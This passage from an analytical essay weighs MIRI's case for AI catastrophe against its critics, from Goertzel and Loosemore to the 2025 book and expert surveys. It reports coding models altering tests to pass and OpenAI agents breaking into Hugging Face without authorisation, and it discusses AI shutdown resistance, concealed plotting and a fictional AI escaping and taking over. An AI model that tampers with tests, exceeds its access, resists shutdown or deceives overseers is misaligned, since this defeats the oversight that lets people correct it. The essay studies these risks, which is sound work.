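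Steinhardt objected that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before would function badly as well as being unfriendly. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are also "what worked the last million times". The argument about the barrel is sound and is the best reason to doubt Goertzel's plan, but it also applies to theories. A researcher who proves something about an imaginary machine has to hope that the real one will resemble it, and she has no observations of real machines to support that hope.

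*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports Goertzel's position, though in an AI era he didn't foresee in detail. If powerful AI systems are scaled-up versions of current ones, lessons from current systems will partly carry over, and a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later. AI companies have followed the first half of Goertzel's plan by building systems and studying how they behave. The second half, in which humanity pauses to choose the next step together, hasn't happened.

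### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

Hibbard wanted to give an AI simple values based on human happiness. The AI would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and its values would grow richer as it learned. In an exchange preserved in Hibbard (2003), Yudkowsky objected that such an AI could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the example, the AI covers the galaxy in tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

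Richard Loosemore, who had argued alongside Goertzel that an intelligence explosion was probable, turned this reply into a full argument. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* begins with an AI nanny whose programmers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and everyone protests. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning and programming could contain errors, and that the protests would be overwhelming evidence of one. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought that a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

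Readers answered him in a long exchange under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* One wrote that the AI in Yudkowsky's examples understands the protests and accepts that its programmers meant something else. Its beliefs change, but its goal was never to do what the programmers meant. An accountant can know what Parliament intended by a tax law and still use the loophole, and nobody would conclude that he is bad at reasoning.

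The same distinction had come up in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), which discusses an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt that this goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser said it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel had already granted that, on his working definition of intelligence, the system's goal doesn't matter as long as it is complex and the system achieves it.

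Loosemore replied that his doctrine was meant to cover this case, in which the machine knows that its plan contradicts its makers' intentions and goes ahead anyway. He accepted that some planning systems would behave that way but didn't think they could ever become dangerous, because their goals would make them behave incoherently all the time. That claim is the weakest step in his argument. A machine whose goal is smiles and which has little power will get them by making people happy, since that is the easiest way, and it will look sensible and helpful while it learns. Yudkowsky had made the same point about the mannequins in 2003.

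Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. He proposed code that makes the AI check each plan with its programmers. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and called it an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI wouldn't have to check with them first. The answer depends on how the check works. An AI that treats approval as a score gains by tampering with the programmers, whereas tampering without asking would break a rule that every plan must be checked first. The designers would still have to define what counts as a plan and what counts as an honest question, or the AI could influence the programmers' answer by the way it asked. Defining these terms is a smaller problem than defining all of human value, but it is part of that problem.

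Loosemore also thought the institute had the wrong sort of machine in mind. Its examples assumed a logical AI with explicit goal statements and a utility function. He preferred what he called "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single badly worded goal can dominate. He argued that no logical AI worked at anything like a human level, while about seven billion people were examples of swarm relaxation.

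### What language models understand

Language models are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine. They are networks of simple elements with no list of goal statements, and they usually interpret people's words as intended. If a user asks one how to produce as many smiles as possible, it won't suggest mannequins unless the user is joking. Hibbard and Loosemore were right that a machine could learn this kind of understanding as part of becoming intelligent, and might do so long before it was powerful.

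Yudkowsky had argued that even a million labelled pictures might not teach a simple network to exclude tiny molecular smiley faces, which made it seem that designers would have to specify human values in daunting detail. Models have since learned much of that detail from ordinary writing, and this weakens the institute's case on that point. In the comments, Loosemore had reluctantly suggested that if an AI had to have a written goal, it should be a long, "vague and generous" statement with a warning against going to extremes. A reader thought this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Some developers now do roughly that by training their models on long statements of principle in plain English, and it works better than the reader had reason to expect.

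But the reply to Loosemore has held up too. Coding models have sometimes altered the tests they were supposed to pass, although they can explain, when asked, why that is cheating. OpenAI's agents did something more serious when they broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test worked. It's hard to believe they had merely misunderstood what their developers wanted. Loosemore's prediction that systems of the swarm type would be "inherently stable" was too optimistic.

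Today's models also offer some evidence about how precise a machine's values have to be. Their values are only roughly human, and most people find them tolerable to deal with, as Goertzel would have expected. But the institute's claim was about a machine powerful enough to push its goal to the limit, and a small flaw that is harmless in a chatbot might be harmful in such a machine. Nobody has been able to test that half of premise 5, and it would be reckless to try.

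### The mathematical programme after 2013

MIRI turned to technical research at the beginning of 2013. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky's group that civilisation wasn't dealing with friendliness, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing results to some AGI project thirty years later, because he thought a project would have to build safety in from the start. Muehlhauser's other reasons were that mathematics attracted cleverer people than strategy did and that academics took it more seriously.

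The visitors raised doubts that seem stronger now than they did then. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked about systems that learn to see by statistical methods, whose inner workings nobody understands, and doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly unworried about the parts but pessimistic about adding friendliness to a large system that someone had already built. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was therefore working on a theory for carefully designed machines even though its director thought the first AGI might well not be one.

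The mathematics was also harder than Yudkowsky had expected. In 2004 he had called the problem of keeping a goal fixed through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory. But a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that will accept a new version of itself only after proving it safe runs into this limit. The new version will act on its own proofs, and the old one can't show that such proofs are trustworthy unless the new version reasons with weaker axioms, so each generation would have to use weaker axioms than the last. In 2013 Paul Christiano was working with MIRI on a system that used probabilities to get around related limits.

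MIRI's researchers also tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off, and published the results in 2015. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down. If the designers add 6 points for being shut down, it has no reason to resist. But then it also has no reason to repair a broken off switch or to build one into its successors. The researchers didn't find a rule that met all their requirements. They had more success in 2016 with a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Other researchers admired the method, but it runs far too slowly for practical use.

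None of this produced a definition of friendliness or a proof that any real system had it. MIRI started new lines of research in 2017, kept most of the results private, and announced in 2020 that the work had largely failed. It later made policy its priority because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. In 2010 the institute had said that the problem was more likely solvable than beyond human ability, and it may still be solvable. But premise 6 has so far been a poor forecast of what researchers could finish in advance.

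Others have continued to seek proof. David Dalrymple set out a plan for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He wanted to combine mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world that people could check, and the agency believed that such models could eventually cover everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that engineers get only estimates about the physical world, never guarantees. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less useful than a proof that it never will. A reader commented on the essay that proving a program harmless to the rest of the world would first require writing down every way the world can be harmed. Goertzel had made the same complaint about goal G fourteen years earlier. In August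 2026 ARIA moved Dalrymple's area of research into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

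## Does the charge of speculation hold against the institute's present argument?

When MIRI stopped expecting a theory of friendliness in time, it became more certain of the danger. In 2010 its researchers had written that an AI "might" reach superintelligence before anyone had adequate safety measures. By December 2024, it thought an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research (MIRI, 2024). Goertzel had to piece the Scary Idea together from hints and blog comments, but something very close to it is now MIRI's official position. MIRI can therefore no longer answer critics by citing its cautious wording, and it should give them the evidence Goertzel asked for that catastrophe is likely.

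### From research to campaigning

MIRI explained its new strategy in January 2024. Some of its staff had found OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's site.

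MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. If they wouldn't do that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. It thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

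The same update supports premise 1 with a poll from autumn 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. These are only guesses, but the median is definite enough to check in the early 2030s.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, made a mild version of the old charge of speculation in a dissenting footnote. She thought public campaigns "using philosophical arguments" were less urgently needed than stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for officials and AI company leaders.

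### What the 2025 book keeps and drops

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) goes through their argument step by step in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. To make a language model, developers arrange billions of numbers in a repeating structure, then run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts the numbers as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them and work out what it will do. They compare the developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its genes will affect its behaviour.

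*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that developers can't choose what a very capable AI will want, that it will want something strange, and that it would win a conflict with humanity. It says that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title leaves out the condition about techniques and understanding. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by a sympathetic reader, objects that the book switches between the two claims. This matters because better techniques could make the title false even if the longer claim is true.

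Premise 1 is firmer than it was in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, but they are sure that people will eventually build a superintelligence. Companies are trying to build one and expect to profit from it. AI may take over AI research, and no law of physics prevents silicon from matching the brain.

The institute now hardly argues for premise 2, fast self-improvement. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier counts two sentences on it in the book's introduction. The premise reappears in the book's story of an AI takeover, where the machine improves itself into a superintelligence.

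The institute has replaced the hand-written utility function in premise 3 with the argument that training produces something like wanting. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, so the institute describes it as "wanting" to win, without claiming that it feels anything. Training reinforces whatever reliably leads to success, and persistent pursuit of a goal usually does. This improves on Omohundro's theorem because it explains how a machine might acquire goals that nobody gave it. But Stockfish, like a chess robot that scores only its current game, has no reason to consider anything beyond the board, and the example doesn't show that training for success produces broader goals.

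The institute still asserts premise 4, now with more confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. They point out that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and that an AI could copy itself in minutes.

They also keep premise 5 but give a new reason for it. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, and people ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness might produce a machine that wants something that was only correlated with helpfulness during training. This argument doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone, so it avoids the problem that language models caused for the old one.

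Premise 6 is the one they have dropped. They think humanity can't solve the problem with anything like its current knowledge and skill. Instead, they propose a treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. According to MIRI, both men think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave the technical problem to those more intelligent humans. Their practical programme depends on a new premise, that rival governments can agree to a halt and enforce it. MIRI doesn't oversell this premise, since it considers the chances low.

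### One test or many

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, agrees that AI could cause catastrophes. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have a "binary" view of something that is "much more continuous". They draw a hard line between present AI and superintelligence, whereas he expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last.

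One of the book's authors replied in the comments on Barak's piece that smooth progress doesn't remove the problem Yudkowsky had described with his barrel, because a method that people can test only on weaker machines must eventually work on one that would kill everyone if the method failed.

The book's online supplement illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Even if he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

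Barak answered that there will be many Bobs, who will start as interns, then manage other Bobs, then perhaps run a town and a province. For the danger to stay hidden, all of them would have to conceal their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. He expects progressively larger failures, and thinks that if humanity loses, it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

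This is a good argument if the machine is already plotting. If such a machine gives itself away once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance that it gets through 10,000 tasks without a slip is about 1 in 22,000. But Bob may have been an honest mayor who never thought of seizing the country until the army reported to him, and no test in the town would have revealed how he would react then. One commenter similarly argued that AI developers might catch every plot they can observe and still miss a brief thought in which the machine put off the question of taking over because it couldn't win yet.

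The book therefore identifies a real limit on testing, but it doesn't show how likely a method is to fail when it crosses the gap. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment isn't always new in a way that matters. A defender of the book answered that an AI able to take over has an incentive to betray people, which weaker AIs mostly lack. He admitted that he had little more to offer, and that the two sides seemed to have "a brute difference in intuition". This step of the argument is supported by reasons but not by measurements.

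Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one real test depends on a fast takeoff, an assumption the book doesn't defend. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't need one. He is right that the danger remains without it, since even slow progress could end with machines that can take over. But Collier is right to question the book's certainty, because slow progress would give people time to study machines that are nearly that powerful. Some of those machines might even try to take over early and fail, as the book's defender also accepted. To justify their certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that such warnings won't help.

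### Analogies, parables and Sable

Many reviewers repeated the old complaint about method. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments, unexamined premises". Each chapter opens with a parable, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* likens to a "Just So Story".

Kraus, a journalist who has worked on AI policy, gives the complaint more substance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving a superintelligence the right goals is as hard as building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers put together. A probe's faults often appear only after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than people can respond, and a security system has to withstand an intelligent opponent. These comparisons illustrate the kind of difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but they can't show how difficult the task is, because the answer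 depends on which comparison one picks. Kraus points out that nuclear weapons developed from ordinary explosives, whereas superintelligence, as things stand, would develop from fairly harmless chat assistants.

He also questions the analogy with evolution. AI companies supervise training, stop it to check the results, set clever tests and make changes, whereas no engineer did this for evolution. The analogy still shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, but it is a poor guide to how large the mismatch will be when somebody is watching for it and trying to correct it.

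Transformer's broadly sympathetic *Book Review* objects that the book can't explain why people keep monkeys around. This example partly supports the book, since more than half of all primate species are at risk of extinction, mostly because people use their forests for other things. But people have also set up reserves for them, so a stronger species isn't always indifferent to weaker ones.

Three chapters are about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer, starts a pandemic, and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus found the story's human characters harder to believe than the machine. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Its plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. By comparison, in July 2026 OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own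 agents about a week after the attack ended.

Rejecting the plot doesn't refute the argument, but the plot covers the step for which the authors have the least evidence, from superior intelligence to victory. In their online supplement, they argue that a superintelligence would get around slow laboratory work by running simulations, extracting more from existing data, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. These are sensible tactics, but nobody knows how much time they would save.

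Luuk used a simulation to try to measure how much the need for slow outside permission would hold back a very intelligent agent. In a purely digital setting, the agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required permission, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The result suggests that institutions could hold back a machine they can't outthink, provided that it can't forge the permission or talk somebody into giving it.

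Kraus suggests that other AI systems could also watch for signs of a plot and help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those systems on humanity's side either, and that they might cooperate with one another and leave people out. This reply works only if ordinary AI systems are also hard to control, which is the point in dispute.

### How sure anyone can be

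Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that forecast depends on premises 1 to 5, each must have a probability of about 99.9%, given those before it. Yudkowsky and Soares could drop premise 2, but the others would still need to be nearly certain, and an analogy with a space probe cannot support probabilities that high.

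Yudkowsky's record doesn't support the institute's argument. According to The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer fairly adds that someone can be overconfident and repeatedly predict doom, yet still be right.

*A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book. It contends that the hopeful view also depends on several claims all being true, and that a person can hardly be more than 90% confident that they all are. On that estimate, a race to superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of ruining the world. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance, and that he knew of nobody who both accepted that figure and thought a global moratorium was the only workable answer.

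A 10% chance of ruin would be reason enough for governments to act, and it would be much easier to defend than the claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares have made their case more open to the charge of speculation than it needs to be by arguing for near-certainty.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt anything new.

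They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that talk of "intelligence" has blurred the two and led people to think human labour will become superfluous. They expect people to work increasingly at directing and controlling AI. A model does good or harm only after someone puts it to use, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene.

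The account has assumptions of its own, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, state several of them openly:

- The main limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
- For the same reason, recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence.
- People can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and doing so isn't especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.
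- Human ability isn't fixed by biology, because it includes skill with tools, and AI is one of the tools.

The first assumption fits the history of electricity, but a machine that can persuade people or break into computers might overcome some of the external limits on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from AI's gradual effects to the conclusion that it resembles past technologies. Those effects might be gradual only at first.

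Their third assumption has fared worst so far, given OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security lapse that ordinary engineering can fix. They may be right, but "not hard" should mean that a leading AI company usually gets it right. Their remark that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement also looks less safe than it did in September 2025, because AI has taken on more of the research in the year since.

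"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable forecasts. It predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. MIRI's critics have long asked it for forecasts of this kind. The second forecast will be awkward to judge, though, because the two sides would first have to agree on what a person's interests are.

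The essay doesn't escape the charge of speculation. It describes itself as stating a worldview "rather than defending a proposition", and it doesn't try to answer opposing arguments point by point. It also concedes that if it is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale. One of its observations does count against the Sable story in particular. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the next five years of AI. His technical forecasts were very accurate, but his forecasts about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He is only one forecaster, but a story in which the whole world fails to notice an AI takeover relies heavily on forecasts about society.

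### What experiments can support

The claim that developers grow their models has the best support, because it describes how developers work. There is also good evidence that training doesn't give them exactly what they want. Chatbots flatter users and have sometimes encouraged delusions.

The evidence for "strange alien purposes" is much weaker. The example given is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023 and that tried to break up Roose's marriage. Collier observes that acting like a jealous lover is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts extremely rare. Flattery also has a familiar explanation, since it keeps people using the product. Models learn from human writing, and so far they have mostly misbehaved in human ways.

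Experiments have begun to provide evidence on whether models pursue anything. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* criticised the book, but the reviewer changed his mind somewhat after reading about one experiment. The models judged a set of work positively about 74% of the time, but judged the same work positively only 3% of the time when told that positive judgments would lead to "punishment". He concluded that the models were choosing according to expected consequences, which is "not yet a goal". Even this may go slightly too far, because a model trained on many accounts of how people respond to threats could imitate the response without seeking or avoiding anything. The unauthorised attacks of 2026 are better evidence of pursuit, because the agents took many steps towards something they hadn't been told to get.

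No experiment has tested whether a superintelligence would keep such a goal, extend it to the whole world, or defeat humanity in pursuit of it. For those steps Yudkowsky and Soares extrapolate from much weaker systems, though their own argument about Bob implies that they shouldn't. If good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence's goals, so is bad behaviour. Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" for this reason. She adds that Yudkowsky also predicted alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft an AI by hand.

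Today's failures can still support a narrower claim, that developers poorly understand their own systems. An engineer who can't explain why a small bridge sways shouldn't build a large one. This is a sound argument for caution, and it doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence would want.

It also suggests what would count as evidence against them. Barak asked whether any result from current AI would change their expectations. One commenter who leaned towards the book's view said he would be substantially moved by models that almost never lied in their reasoning, deleted users' code or drove anyone into psychosis. Alternatively, he would accept a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small works. That language model dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards. He added that probably neither result would change his overall view. Another commenter warned against the first test, because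 developers who reduce failure rates may mistake that for solving the underlying problem. Nobody has yet passed the second test, which is harder to pass by accident.

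## Did most AI researchers share the objection, and who has changed their mind?

In 2010 Kruel asked the institute to explain why most scientists working on AI disagreed with it. He assumed that they disagreed, and he was probably right, but hardly anyone had asked them. The evidence from those years consists of a panel, a magazine issue, a set of emails and a one-question poll. Most of the researchers involved doubted the institute's scenario, but few explained why.

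### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society for the field. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the panel. The members talked by email for several months and met in California in February 2009. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, they were to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties about AI.

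Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Those are roughly premises 2 and 4. They didn't report how many members were sceptical. The subgroup that had studied the question suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but the report doesn't give the reasons. The closest it comes is a remark that AI had progressed gradually and that AI scientists themselves found the pace somewhat disappointing.

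Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, so that technical work could show how likely each version was. That was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the subgroup's confidence that an explosion was unlikely. The panel also favoured more research on verifying what complex systems will do, which is related to the work the institute wanted donors to fund but less ambitious.

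In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study of that name, a much longer effort to follow the effects of AI, back to the panel.

### A magazine's special issue

*IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor gave his own view, writing that "the emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake". He explained that the magazine had invited about half a dozen people whose work had impressed its editors, and that most of them had not taken a public position.

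He was mainly attacking Kurzweil's promise that people alive today might live indefinitely as software. Most of the articles were about consciousness, the brain, economics or nanotechnology. The subtitle of the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) described the story of the singularity as "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Vinge's piece came last. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this on analogies with the speed of computer worms and the rise of early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals, but neither analogy is about a machine that redesigns itself.

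Rodney Brooks wrote the main article by a builder of intelligent machines in IEEE Spectrum's issue *The Singularity* (2008). In an abridged version of the issue, he expected people to build AGI one day, though he strongly suspected it wouldn't be before 2030. He thought it would arrive gradually, and that people would stay ahead of their machines by putting the same technology into their own heads. He therefore accepted part of premise 1 but rejected premises 2 and 4.

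The magazine also printed short answers from well-known figures in science and technology. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical but admitted that he didn't know why. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and was trying to model AI on the brain, thought machines more intelligent than people might arrive quickly. But he ruled out runaway growth because exponential growth uses up resources at an exponential rate. The computer designer Gordon Bell, however, basically supported the idea, and John Casti, who built simulations of complex human systems, thought it scientifically sound and questioned only the date.

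These people were not a sample of AI researchers, and the magazine didn't claim they were. Few of them worked on AI. Hawkins's point about resources bears on the institute's premises, but much of what the group said about uploading minds does not.

### Kruel's emails

Kruel began questioning experts in 2011. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 people who answered him but doesn't report how many he wrote to, so we can't calculate a response rate. He asked for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe. Twenty gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

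People who thought human-level AI was as implausible as faster-than-light travel would not have given these answers. The middle date also looks reasonable in 2026, now that AI systems do a good deal of professional programming and some original mathematics.

Kruel then asked for the probability that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction. He meant a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe, so the question was almost exactly a test of Goertzel's Scary Idea. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, Tim Finin one in a thousand, and Peter Gacs about 1%. Pei Wang, who works on AGI, didn't think it made much sense to talk about a probability here.

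Michael Dyer disagreed with nearly all of them. He was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would go extinct unless their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

AI Impacts concludes that most of Kruel's respondents found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Because Kruel asked about extinction directly, their answers are the best evidence that researchers of the time rejected the institute's conclusion. Roughly speaking, many agreed with the institute that people would build such machines within decades, which is the first half of premise 1, but didn't expect the machines to kill everyone.

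The series has weaknesses as a survey. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Littman, but also the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. Kruel revised his questions twice, so not everyone answered the same ones. AI Impacts could classify 27 of the participants, and 10 of those were AGI researchers, who may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues.

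### A roboticist who was frightened on some days

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers wrote on his website, years before anyone polled him, that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights out of me" (*What about the Singularity?*, 2006).

He imagined his lab building a human-level AI at noon one Friday. Everyone leaves to celebrate without shutting down the computers and comes back at noon on Monday. If the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to decide what to do next. It might destroy humanity, either deliberately or by accident while learning something else, or it might simply leave.

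Yet Kuipers also wrote that he didn't worry about this "all that much", because the AI would probably have gone insane from boredom by Monday. That is a poor reason for comfort, because nobody has shown that a machine would get bored as people do, and the institute's rule against guessing an AI's motives from human nature applies here. He ended by wondering whether people in 2050 would laugh at his fear, as people now laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. But the physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, and no such calculation exists for the scenario Kuipers described.

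His essay shows that unease about the idea wasn't confined to people outside the field. He was one researcher, though, and an ambivalent one.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, was running the Allen Institute for AI by 2016. In March of that year, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 (41%) replied. Etzioni asked only one question, which was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

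| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented this as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted Russell as unworried, though he is one of the best-known researchers concerned about the risk. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

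They preferred a survey by Bostrom of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is a better question, but the result is less alarming than it sounds, since "on balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. Among delegates at a conference on AGI, 64% completed the survey, compared with 31% across all the groups Bostrom surveyed, and they tended to predict earlier dates than other respondents.

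Etzioni conceded little in his reply, but he apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

His argument was much better than his poll. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". This is an objection to premise 3, similar to Karnofsky's about tools, and its merit doesn't depend on how many of the 193 fellows agree with it.

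None of the fellows polled expected superintelligence within ten years, and they turned out to be right when that period ended in March 2026.

### Why so few experts engaged

The institute was in a weak position to win these people over. It had few peer-reviewed papers and published most of its work on its own websites and blogs. Its founder had no degree. In 2012 Karnofsky counted the lack of impressive endorsements against it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he later described how much this had influenced him and recalled that a broad variety of people thought the institute's views "wacky" and "silly". He had also noticed that its staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

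The last of these facts is evidence against the staff's judgment, because they had nothing to suggest that they could do it. The founder's lack of a degree matters less. Qualifications help when a reader has to take something on trust, such as the result of an experiment he can't repeat, but they help much less with an argument that is laid out in full. Goertzel, Hanson and Karnofsky all found gaps in the institute's case by reading it, and those gaps would have been the same whatever degrees Yudkowsky held.

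A busy professor can't read everything, so she can reasonably start with work that other experts have checked. But if she hasn't read the institute's argument, her doubts show only that it didn't look worth her time, so they shouldn't count as an expert verdict.

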